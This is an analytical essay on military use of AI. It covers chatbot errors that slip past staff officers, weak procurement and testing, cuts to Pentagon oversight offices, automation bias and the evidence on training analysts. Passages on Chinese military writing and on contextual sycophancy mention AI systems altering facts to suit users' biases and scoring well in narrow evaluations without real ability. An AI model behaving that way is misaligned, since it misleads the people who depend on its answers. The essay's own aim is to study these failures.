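Newer models make things up less often than older ones, as The Maritime Executive notes, but they still make mistakes. The model behind the report on the ship is unknown, so no published error rate applies to that case. In a hypothetical example of what happens as models improve, a careful staff officer catches 90% of obvious errors, such as a ship in a landlocked country, and 20% of plausible ones, such as a wrong guess about a pump.

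| Per 1,000 answers | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 0 |
| Plausible errors | 20 | 10 |
| Errors the officer catches | 76 | 2 |
| Errors that get through | 24 | 8 |

The newer model is better, since only a third as many errors get past the officer. But the officer now catches 20% of the errors instead of 76%, despite being just as careful as before, because the errors the newer model still makes are the ones that look most like correct answers. In practice the officer would probably also become less careful, as people do with aids that are nearly always right.

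The newer model makes ten errors in 1,000 answers, but the officer notices only two and may conclude from that experience that it makes about two.

The improvement also shrinks if people use the better model more. If the officer's unit asks the newer model three times as many questions, 24 errors get through, as many as before. If GenAI.mil's half a million near-daily users each get five answers a day, and one answer in 10,000 contains a serious error that the user misses, the military-wide total is 250 such errors a day.

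Most chatbot errors will do little harm, because they end up in slides and travel forms. But alarming errors are more likely to reach commanders, because an analyst will forward a report of nuclear components to everyone who might have to act on it and will probably leave a report of dairy equipment in the file. If real discoveries of nuclear components are very rare, a large share of these alarming reports could be false.

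### Mistakes without AI, and help in finding them

Intelligence analysts made serious mistakes long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. The accusation caused a dispute between the American and Chinese governments.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its sources. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". An analyst writing the report about the ship without AI might have made the same mistake, but would have had more time and more reasons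 to go back to the manifest.

AI also has benefits. According to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, where the analyst worked, said in August that faster analysis with AI made possible missions that special operators could not have carried out years ago. In May, AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) had listed Bradley among the military leaders who were cautious about AI.

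Intelligence agencies have used generative AI since at least 2019. Fortune (2024) reports that the contractor Rhombus Power used it that year in an operation called Sable Spear to summarise evidence for possible criminal cases, which saved a great deal of work. This is a good use because an investigator can compare each summary with the evidence. Fortune also reports that the company later predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty. This prediction is harder to evaluate because one success cannot show whether the company's percentages are well calibrated.

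Chatbots could plausibly help find mistakes too. An analyst can give one a draft report along with the documents behind it and ask which sentences have no support. A wrong objection would take the analyst a minute or two to check, while a correct one may prevent an operation like the one against the Chinese ship. Asking for peaceful uses of the 40 pumps, for example, would take only a few seconds, and the answer would probably include making freeze-dried food. The chatbot will miss some errors, particularly if the same model wrote the draft, so the analyst cannot treat the sentences it does not flag as verified.

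## How institutions field systems too early or too widely

Before a chatbot reaches an analyst on a military network, officials have watched a demonstration, signed a contract, decided how much testing the software needs and chosen which units will get it. They can overestimate the system at any of these steps, and the analyst usually has no way to tell. The analyst may reasonably assume that somebody has checked whether the chatbot is good enough for the work.

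### From demonstration to purchase

Even an honest demonstration can mislead a buyer. Suppose ten companies show their detectors to a procurement team, each using 20 hidden vehicles, and every detector would find 70% of vehicles in the long run. Some will do better than others by luck. On average, the best of the ten will find about 17 of the 20, and the team will buy that detector and record its performance as 85%. In a second test on new vehicles, the same detector would find about 70%, so a buyer should never treat the score that won the contract as an estimate of performance.

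Sellers and sponsors also choose what to measure, and speed is easier to show than accuracy. Turse reports that an AI assistant developed by the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. The figure does not show whether the faster assessment lists the same schools and clinics. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (November 2026) described the company's new focus on civilian protection. Buyers who hear that pitch should ask how many known civilian sites the software misses.

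Once a military has bought a system, the money spent becomes a reason to field it. The Army psychologist John Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so error-prone that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. According to Hawley, quoted in *Machine Failing*, the Army gave soldiers the interface anyway because it had already paid for it.

### The USS McCain collision

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces such failures to the order of steps in military software development. In the "waterfall" model, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the product, and operators try it near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps, which found that 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions were made in the concept stage. An engineer who worked on Aegis recalled that after the Navy received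 the software requirements, it came back for only one meeting, which lasted a few hours.

Ding's most detailed example outside air defence is the collision of 21 August 2017, when the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned sharply to port near Singapore and hit an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. About an hour earlier, the commanding officer had switched the navigation system to its backup mode, which let crew at different stations take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. Their touch screens also gave less physical feedback than mechanical throttles. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the design had made the crew's errors more likely.

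The sailors had not overestimated the system. Operators told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and ignored fault warnings because the display was hard to read. The commander had become used to the backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards, partly because some automated functions had been hard to understand in sea trials. The Navy had modernised the system without consulting its own human-factors experts. It surveyed its crews only after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. It dismissed the ship's top officers but held nobody accountable for the software's development.

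Ding acknowledges that the crew was acutely tired and poorly trained on the system, so better design might not have prevented the collision. Three of the four cases in the article are accidents, and accidents cannot show how often software developed in the same way works safely. The McCain case is still good evidence that an institution can keep trusting a system that its own operators have learned to work around.

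### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as officials have called the Pentagon since September 2025. The strategy is a six-page memo to senior leaders and commanders, with orders and deadlines.

| What Hegseth ordered | Deadline or consequence |
|---|---|
| Each military department, combatant command and agency picks at least three AI projects to speed up | 30 days |
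| Each service chief and combatant commander appoints a lead for AI integration | 30 days |
| The latest commercial models reach users | 30 days after public release |
| Contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use" | 180 days |
| Exercises make meaningful use of AI and autonomy | Those that do not face a budget review |

Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with rules on data sharing, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. On its face, that power covers the department's own directives, including the one on autonomous weapons. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

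The strategy still calls for testing. Hegseth wants continuous experiments in the field, operator feedback within days, and measures of how much people use each system and how it affects missions. Future funding will depend mainly on those measures. The public memo sets no maximum error rate and does not require anyone to measure errors, although "mission impact" could include errors if officials define it that way. Usage is a poor substitute for an error rate, because a chatbot that is convincingly wrong may attract as many users as one that is right.

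Whether 30 days is long enough to test a new model depends on how many tasks people will use it for. If a model makes a serious error in a share *p* of its answers, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

To be 95% sure that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers, testers need about 3,000 answers with no serious errors. At two minutes each, this takes 100 hours, which three people could finish in a week. But the result holds only for the task they tested. Testing fifty tasks would take 5,000 hours, or about 30 people working full time for a month.

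### How use spreads

Approval usually covers a product or a network, while the risk depends on the task. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) describes agreements announced on 1 May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put advanced AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". That phrase covers both tidying a supply report and judging what a ship is carrying. A staff that gets good results with supply reports may start using the model on cargo manifests without anybody deciding that it is fit for them. If funding depends on how much the model is used, its sponsors have little reason to object.

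Procedures can then make reliance on the software permanent. Suppose a headquarters requires officers to give a written reason for rejecting the software's assessment but not for accepting it. An officer who doubts an assessment at the end of a long shift will tend to accept it anyway. The budget review in Hegseth's strategy puts similar pressure on whole units, because an exercise planner who leaves AI out now has to defend the exercise's funding.

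### Fewer testers and fewer investigators

Tests can be too easy even when nobody shortens them. In trials of Aegis, according to *Machine Failing*, mock attacks came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell that an event was about to begin when aircraft left the test zone. In 1983, Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, as an independent check on such problems. Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office on 27 May 2025, more than seven months before the AI strategy. He said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work there, and he projected savings of $300 million a year.

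Reports of the cut's size differ because they count different things. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) describes a planned cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) counts authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30 (76%) and then recovered to 45. Its figures come from an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Yet the table by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, perhaps because the table omits some. By any of these counts, the order removed at least half of the office.

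The number of weapon programmes that the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of those removed had finished testing or no longer existed. Even so, the load per authorised civilian post rose from between 2.1 and 3.0 programmes before the cut, depending on the baseline, to 3.8 in January 2026. Staff told GAO that they had received programmes outside their expertise. The reorganisation also eliminated a unit that handled emerging technologies. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route.

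GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. It reported a higher risk of undocumented faults but did not confirm any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops, and its audit covered weapon programmes in general, not AI specifically. Former officials told Defense One that the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the services do their own testing. But a second opinion is needed because a service that has committed its budget to a weapon is not a neutral judge of it.

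The Pentagon also lost many of the people who study harm to civilians. Turse reports that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and that the team at Central Command went from ten to one. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that work on the wider civilian-harm plan had stalled and partly reversed. The Army had stopped funding a database of incidents and the instructors for "red teams", whose job includes questioning whether a target is what planners think it is. The plan had already suffered from slow hiring and weak guidance. The Joint Staff disputed several of the findings but, according to the inspector general, offered no new evidence. A letter from Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, cites press reports, not the inspector general, for the figure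 that about 90% of the civilian-harm mission is gone.

These cuts affect what the institution believes about its systems, because

errors on record = errors made × share of errors discovered

If 100 strikes hit the wrong place and investigators uncover half, commanders learn of 50 mistakes. If a smaller team uncovers only two, the targeting process appears to make one twenty-fifth as many mistakes. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper said he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, and that the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The low number of investigations is therefore not evidence of a low error rate.

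### Whether delay costs more than haste

Officials argue that caution also does harm, because soldiers go without a good system while it is being tested, and an enemy who fields one sooner gains an advantage. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, believes the department has historically used too little AI.

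A disaster in the 1991 Gulf War partly supports the case for fielding systems quickly. A Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, because a timing error in its software grew the longer the computer ran. As *Machine Failing* recounts, specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without a restart. A faster update might have saved those soldiers, but so might better knowledge of how crews used the system. The M16 rifle in Vietnam is evidence against fielding quickly. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* recalls that troops received it without cleaning kits and before anyone understood its flaws, and that it jammed in firefights.

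The answer depends on how soon a bad system would reveal itself. Suppose a test takes *T* months and reliably shows whether a system works. Let *p* be the chance that it works, *B* the benefit per month if it does, *C* the harm per month if it does not, and *M* the number of months before anyone would notice a bad system in use. Testing first is better when

(1 − *p*) × *C* × *M* > *p* × *B* × *T*

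If a system has an 80% chance of working, and the benefit and harm are equal, testing is worth the delay only when *M* is more than four times *T*. A two-month test is therefore worthwhile only if a bad system would go unnoticed for more than eight months. People notice within hours when software crashes, so the officials are right about that kind of failure. But a detector could mislabel water tankers for years before anyone noticed, especially if few people investigate strikes. Cutting testers makes it more likely that a bad system will be fielded, and cutting investigators increases *M*.

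A dangerous rival raises *B* and so favours a shorter test. But officials can lower *C* by giving the system to one unit first and keeping the old procedure running alongside it. This takes much less time than a full test and lets some soldiers use the system at once.

### When early use teaches operators a system's limits

Hegseth's demand for quick feedback from operators resembles Ding's remedy. This approach worked during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when the US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house software unit. The airlift grew to 2,627 flights, more than the developers had planned for, and the tool began to have trouble loading. Within 12 hours the engineers had made several fixes, testing each in a separate copy of the system while liaison officers spoke to the users.

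Everybody could see that failure and could reach the people able to fix it. The McCain's sailors also learned their system's limits through use, but their knowledge stayed on the bridge, where it led to a disabled touch screen. With a chatbot, even the operator may learn nothing, because a summary that omits a crucial paragraph reads as well as a complete one. Quick feedback captures only the errors users notice, so somebody has to compare outputs with the truth to find the rest. Ding also cautions that the Kabul airlift was a single mission and that the same approach may not suit nuclear command.

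In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for weapons testing, including earlier involvement of testers and continuing input from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. It had addressed none of them by 12 August 2026, according to a letter from members of Congress to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

### Warnings from China and India

China's military press often warns about over-reliance on AI. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports that the People's Liberation Army Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, published 45 articles in 2018 asserting that a human commander has the final say over AI, and 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share with this message grew only from about 5% to 6%. The newspaper also warns of systems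 with "high score, low ability", which do well in evaluation because their training data were narrow. In 2026 it called AI's tendency to alter facts to suit a user's biases a "severe threat" (Liu, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*).

China's leader, Xi Jinping, has removed most of the country's top commanders, which gives frightened officers a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. Decision-support software that learns from their reports would learn the exaggerations too. Lim found no article in the collection that made this connection, but an official newspaper could hardly print it, so its absence does not show that officers are unaware of the problem. Image detectors are much less exposed to this problem because they learn from sensors. American commanders face far milder pressure, but those whose budgets depend on using AI also have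 a motive to report that it works.

China has kept buying military AI despite the warnings. Lim cites a study that examined thousands of procurement requests and found the Chinese military prototyping AI for targeting, cyber operations and decision support at a pace that should concern Washington. American officials therefore have reason to think they are in a race, but the pace of China's prototyping is not evidence that its systems work.

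Shaw's *Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making*, a 2026 brief for the military think tank CENJOWS, criticises India's institutions more directly. The algorithms in imported systems, such as the Russian S-400 air defence missile, are often trade secrets, so India cannot examine how they classify targets. India's official framework for trustworthy AI mainly evaluates the software and includes little about the people using it. Shaw adds that thin air at high altitude impairs the judgement of soldiers in the Himalayas, so tests with rested crews at sea level do not represent the soldiers who will operate the system there.

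Shaw also describes an incentive to defer to the software. A commander who overrides it and fails may be blamed for ignoring intelligence, while one who follows it with disastrous results can say that it indicated a valid target. The brief has no data on how Indian officers behave, but the reasoning would apply in any military that investigates overrides more harshly than approvals.

### Who can refuse

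Several people can stop or limit a deployment, and each has only part of the information needed.

| Who | What they can do | What they know | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Decline a sale; restrict uses if the contract allows | Training data and internal tests | Results in the field, especially secret ones |
| Independent test office | Report poor results or inadequate tests to the Secretary and Congress | Results for the programmes it oversees | Staff, and sight of most fast-track programmes |
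| Secretary of Defense | Halt a programme | Quarterly reports on the services' progress with AI | Errors that nobody has measured |
| Congress | Withhold money or change the law | Audits and testimony | The test office's annual reports, which were gone from its website by 31 July 2026 |
| Field commander | Restrict the system in the command's own operations | The local terrain, enemy and civilians | Error rates under those conditions |
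| Analyst | Reject single outputs | Mistakes met in daily work | Whether other analysts see the same ones |

Hegseth's strategy weakens some of these checks. A vendor that signs an "any lawful use" contract gives up its say over particular tasks, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive a test without showing that the system would have passed. Field commanders keep their authority over operations but must also meet adoption deadlines.

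The field commander is probably the best person to refuse a particular use, because the decision depends on local conditions and does not require cancelling the whole programme. To make that decision, the commander needs the test results for that task and a list of any tests that officials waived. Without the list, a commander can easily mistake an untested system for one that passed.

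## What training can and cannot change

Even when a commander allows a system only for suitable tasks, its users have to notice when it is wrong. Militaries rely mostly on training for this, partly because a course is quicker to arrange than new software. Training includes several very different activities, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Kind of training | Intended effect | Evidence |
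|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | People know how AI works and fails | Mixed; courses with practice seem to do better than reading |
| Instruction on one system's limits | People expect the right things of that system | Modest effects, larger for information about the case at hand |
| Practice in which the system fails without warning | People check the system | Fewer errors, but only of the kind they practised |
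| Drills without the system | People can still do the job themselves | Good reasons, few measurements |
| Specialist careers | A unit has someone who can evaluate a system | Expertise reduces errors but does not prevent them |

### Courses about AI in general

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a minimal form of training by randomly assigning some high school seniors to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong, and they adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this rate. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, it made students reject more of the correct advice.

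A longer course doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They worked on six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group got error-free suggestions. The other got suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted, and it scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, adds that the physicians came from several institutions in Pakistan. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped.

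The best result for a short course comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), which compared 76 pupils at a French middle school who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. The workshop explained why chatbots make mistakes and had pupils practise predicting whether a question would get a good answer, putting it to the chatbot, judging the reply and trying again if necessary. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved science problems with a chatbot and a suggested question for each problem. Half of the questions left out information the chatbot needed.

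Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor questions, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether a reply was correct, and their final answers were modestly better. They accepted good questions about as often as the other pupils, so the workshop had not simply made them suspicious of everything.

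The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial. The timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, 27 pupils who had attended it missed the test, and nobody knows whether the effect lasted beyond two days. It is still plausible that practice explains why this result differed from Puppart and Aru's, although the tasks and the pupils' ages differed too.

Chatbots' tendency to agree with the user is also hard to counter with training. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that users' own mistakes spread into the chatbot's replies, worsening both the advice and the users' final work. Training in AI literacy and prompt writing reduced the direct copying of users' wrong rankings but did not stop their errors from spreading. An intelligence analyst might likewise learn to ask what a ship's cargo is normally used for, but still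 reveal a suspicion of nuclear smuggling elsewhere in the conversation.

Instruction about one particular system can be more useful, depending on its content and wording. Behzad and colleagues found that a score for each case helps people more than a general accuracy figure. In an experiment in a medical setting, stressing how often an AI system was wrong did more to stop people from following its errors than stressing how often it was right, although each figure implies the other. In briefings, analysts should therefore be told that one alert in five is wrong rather than that the detector is 80% reliable.

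### Practice in which the system fails

A warning that a machine can fail has much less effect than seeing it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 2008). When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check all of this by calling up tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the last four minutes.

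The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the rest, it did not respond to two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenters made sure those students found out. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled 11 faults correctly, missed two and gave a false diagnosis of the last.

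| | Warned only | Warned, and saw the aid miss faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The drop from 80% to 18% is large, but the groups were small, so it represents about 8 people out of 10 compared with 2 out of 11. By the second missed fault, the group that had only been warned did almost as well, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first one. The practice therefore mainly prevented people's first mistake. That gain is small in a simulator but matters more for an air defence crew, whose first mistake may be to shoot down an aircraft.

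The practice did not reduce commission errors. Nearly three-quarters of the students accepted the false diagnosis, whichever training they had received. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who met false diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. People apparently learn to distrust the particular function that failed. This is sensible, since an aid can raise alarms reliably but misdiagnose their causes, but it means a course has to include every important kind of failure. Analysts who have practised only on wrong flags may still overlook the tanks that a detector does not flag.

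Later experiments support this. In one, 88 engineering students used a newer version of the same simulation. At the end of the session, 20% of those who had never seen the aid fail followed a false diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had met one at the start. The students who had seen the early failure slowly regained trust in the aid as it gave correct answers, but they kept checking almost everything. In another experiment, 45 people took a test a week after training. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very likely to accept its false diagnoses.

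The size of the benefit on a military system is hard to predict. Among people who had not seen a false diagnosis before, 74% followed one in the first experiment and 20% did in the later one, though the task was nearly the same. All of these experiments also tested students using simple diagnostic aids, and the longest test lasted a few hours.

Some people check the evidence and still accept a wrong answer. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, about 20% of the students who followed the false diagnosis had first called up all the information that contradicted it. In the experiment with 88 students, 5 of the 11 who went wrong had done the same, and 4 of those 5 could not correctly report what they had seen. These errors fall between the two forms of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish, because the operator neither skips the evidence nor knowingly disregards it.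 A course that rewards analysts for opening the right image could make this worse by training them to check without paying attention. An instructor can instead ask them to say what they see, such as a turret and tracks, before they accept a flag.

### Expertise and the loss of skill

Experts resist wrong advice better than beginners, but not as well as one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

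| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the experts did hardly better than the beginners. A military that judges its analysts by their results with a mostly accurate system could therefore conclude that it no longer needs the experienced ones, and would discover its mistake when the system failed. But experience does not protect against every kind of error. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

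Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained why automation can increase the need for skill. An operator usually has to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, and so needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. But an operator whose machine does the work every day gets little practice. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) describes a related danger in medicine, which is that people treat the machine's output as a substitute for their own search and analysis.

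Experiments with the life-support simulation suggest that people lose mainly the skills they stop using. Students whose aid also carried out repairs were later no better at keeping the system stable by hand than they had been at the start, while students with simpler aids had improved. But all the groups had kept checking faults for themselves, and all had become better at diagnosing them.

An analyst who confirms or rejects a detector's flags keeps practising how to recognise targets but not how to search for them. The unit needs that search skill when the detector misses a tank or has to be switched off, so drills without the detector should concentrate on searching unmarked images. If an analyst gets through a third as many images without the detector, working one shift in ten without it reduces the total number of images reviewed by only about 7%.

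Some militaries also train specialists. In December 2025 the US Army created a career field, 49B, for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning. Such an officer could test a detector locally, tabulate how often each confidence score has been right, and tell a commander that a vendor's figure does not apply. Few analysts have the time or training to do this. But one specialist cannot check every flag, and colleagues may assume that the specialist has already checked the ones they are about to approve.

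### What current courses teach

The US Marine Corps requires every Marine, active or reserve, to complete a Basic AI Course by 31 December 2026. The course takes about 45 minutes and, according to the official order quoted in DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates ‘Basic AI’ training course for all troops* (2026), "emphasizes awareness rather than technical expertise". New Marines must take it within 12 months of finishing entry-level training, and nobody has to repeat it. It covers key AI concepts and uses, and links to the GenAI.mil portal. According to Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end* (2026), it consists of interview-style segments with experts and includes "responsible use considerations". Neither article mentions an exercise in which Marines have to find a chatbot's mistake. Intermediate and advanced courses are in development.

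Other parts of the Pentagon are taking similar steps. The Air Force announced in May that it would teach every airman basic AI literacy, according to Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (2026). *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported in December that the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was working on requirements that a senior training official called "very basic".

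Congress has so far asked for narrower training. Section 1515 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), requires the Pentagon to add the "unique cybersecurity challenges" of using AI to its mandatory cybersecurity training by 18 December 2026. This could teach a staff officer not to paste secret documents into a public chatbot, but it need not cover how often chatbots are wrong. Cybersecurity staff can expect more, since in November a senior official called AI a "fundamental requirement" of their training (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*).

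A few courses are more tailored to particular jobs. Army War College faculty taught a two-day course to Pennsylvania National Guard soldiers and civilian staff in February. *AI education enhances workforce productivity* (Smith, 2026) reports that the course covered how soldiers think through problems and decide where AI can responsibly help with planning and staff work. *Tailoring generative AI* (Hawkins, 2025) describes work led by the Air Force Research Laboratory on separate generative-AI training for different roles.

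A 45-minute AI course can usefully teach 18-year-old recruits that chatbots invent things. It can reasonably leave out the error rates of a tank detector, since a finance clerk taking the course will never use one. But it cannot prepare anyone to judge whether a particular alert is right, because that depends on the system, the place and the number of real targets there. A commander who sees "AI training complete" in an analyst's record may mistake it for a qualification to use the detector.

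### Whether a short course can do harm

A short course could also raise people's confidence faster than their skill. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* summarises research from Aalto University in Finland in which people overestimated how well they had done with ChatGPT, and those who knew more about AI overestimated it more. In the nine-country experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people with a little background in AI were the most willing to change their answers on its advice. But the researchers did not choose who learned about AI in either study, so the confident people may have been the kind who seek out new technology. Puppart and Aru did choose, and their short text caused the opposite problem by making students reject good advice.

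A course can also do harm by persuading Marines to use a chatbot more. Suppose a course raises the share of the chatbot's errors that Marines catch from 30% to 40%, so the share they miss falls from 70% to 60%. If their use of the chatbot also grows by more than a sixth (70/60 ≈ 1.17), the total number of missed errors rises. The extra use may still be worth it if most of it is for low-stakes work such as travel forms.

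The Marine Corps could use its planned intermediate course to test whether training improves how Marines judge chatbot answers. It could randomly choose who takes the course first, then give the same set of chatbot answers, some of them wrong, to 400 Marines who have taken it and 400 who are still waiting. The margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a useful improvement. Asking Marines how competent they feel would not be an adequate substitute, because pupils' ratings of their own understanding of AI in the French school did not reliably predict how they behaved with it.

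### A certificate for one detector

Training for the battalion whose detector finds tanks in drone video might take two weeks. On the first day, analysts learn what the label "tank" covers, what the detector confuses with tanks, and how many of its alerts have been right in the local area. They then spend two days searching images without the detector to set a baseline for each analyst. For the next week, they use the detector and learn after each image whether it was right. The instructors include false alerts and missed tanks without saying when. The analysts spend the last two days taking the test and reviewing the results.

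The test has 250 images. The detector correctly flagged a tank in 100 of them, flagged something else in 50, and missed a tank in 50. The other 50 are empty. An analyst has to reach the pass mark for each of the four groups.

| | Right flags accepted (of 100) | Wrong flags rejected (of 50) | Missed tanks found (of 50) | Empty images cleared (of 50) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass mark** | 90 | 40 | 35 | 45 | none |
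| Accepts whatever the software shows | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 60% |
| Rejects every flag | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 40% |
| Checks flags but never searches | 95 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 78% |
| Passes | 92 | 42 | 37 | 46 | 87% |

The third analyst scores 78% overall but overlooks nine in ten of the missed tanks, which a single total would not show. One would expect this result from training that included only wrong flags. Requiring analysts to accept right flags matters just as much, because otherwise they could do well on wrong flags by distrusting every flag.

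The test needs 50 planted errors because luck has a large effect on short tests. An analyst who catches 70% of wrong flags on average has an 8% chance of catching the 40 out of 50 needed to pass. On a test with only 10 wrong flags and a pass mark of 8, the same analyst would pass 38% of the time. An analyst who catches 90% on average would pass the 50-error test 99% of the time.

The value of an analyst's certificate depends on where the battalion is. Suppose an analyst accepts 90% of the detector's correct flags and rejects 80% of its wrong ones. In the desert, where 80 of every 100 flags are correct, the analyst forwards 72 correct flags and 4 wrong ones, so 95% of the forwarded flags are correct. In the winter forest, where only 40 of every 100 are correct, the analyst forwards 36 correct flags and 12 wrong ones, so only 75% are correct. Reaching 95% there would require rejecting about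 97% of the wrong flags, which few people could probably do among snow-covered trees. Certifying the analyst therefore does not make the detector fit for choosing targets in the forest.

People also look harder when they know they are being tested, so after certification the battalion should keep planting a few errors in ordinary shifts, at roughly the rate at which real ones occur. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors, and the software has to remove them before they reach a targeting officer, because a planted tank on a strike list would be worse than not testing.

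After each major update, testers run the old and new versions on the same images to find new errors. If the new version misses tanks under netting, the analysts practise on those and take a shorter test. Until they pass, they use the detector only to decide where a drone looks next. A battalion can manage this with one or two updates a year. With a new model every month, as the Pentagon's AI strategy intends for commercial models, it would have to skip some updates or let the practice and test become a formality. The full procedure makes sense only for people whose mistakes could lead to an attack or a false intelligence report, not for the 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil.

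### Problems that training cannot solve

An analyst who has time to check only 30 of every 50 alerts, and who catches 80% of the errors in those 30, catches only 48% of all errors. More training might raise the 80% to 95%, and the total to 57%. Adding an equally skilled second analyst would raise the total to 80%, because together they could check every alert. A commander who responds to missed errors by ordering another course may therefore be spending the analysts' time on the less effective remedy.

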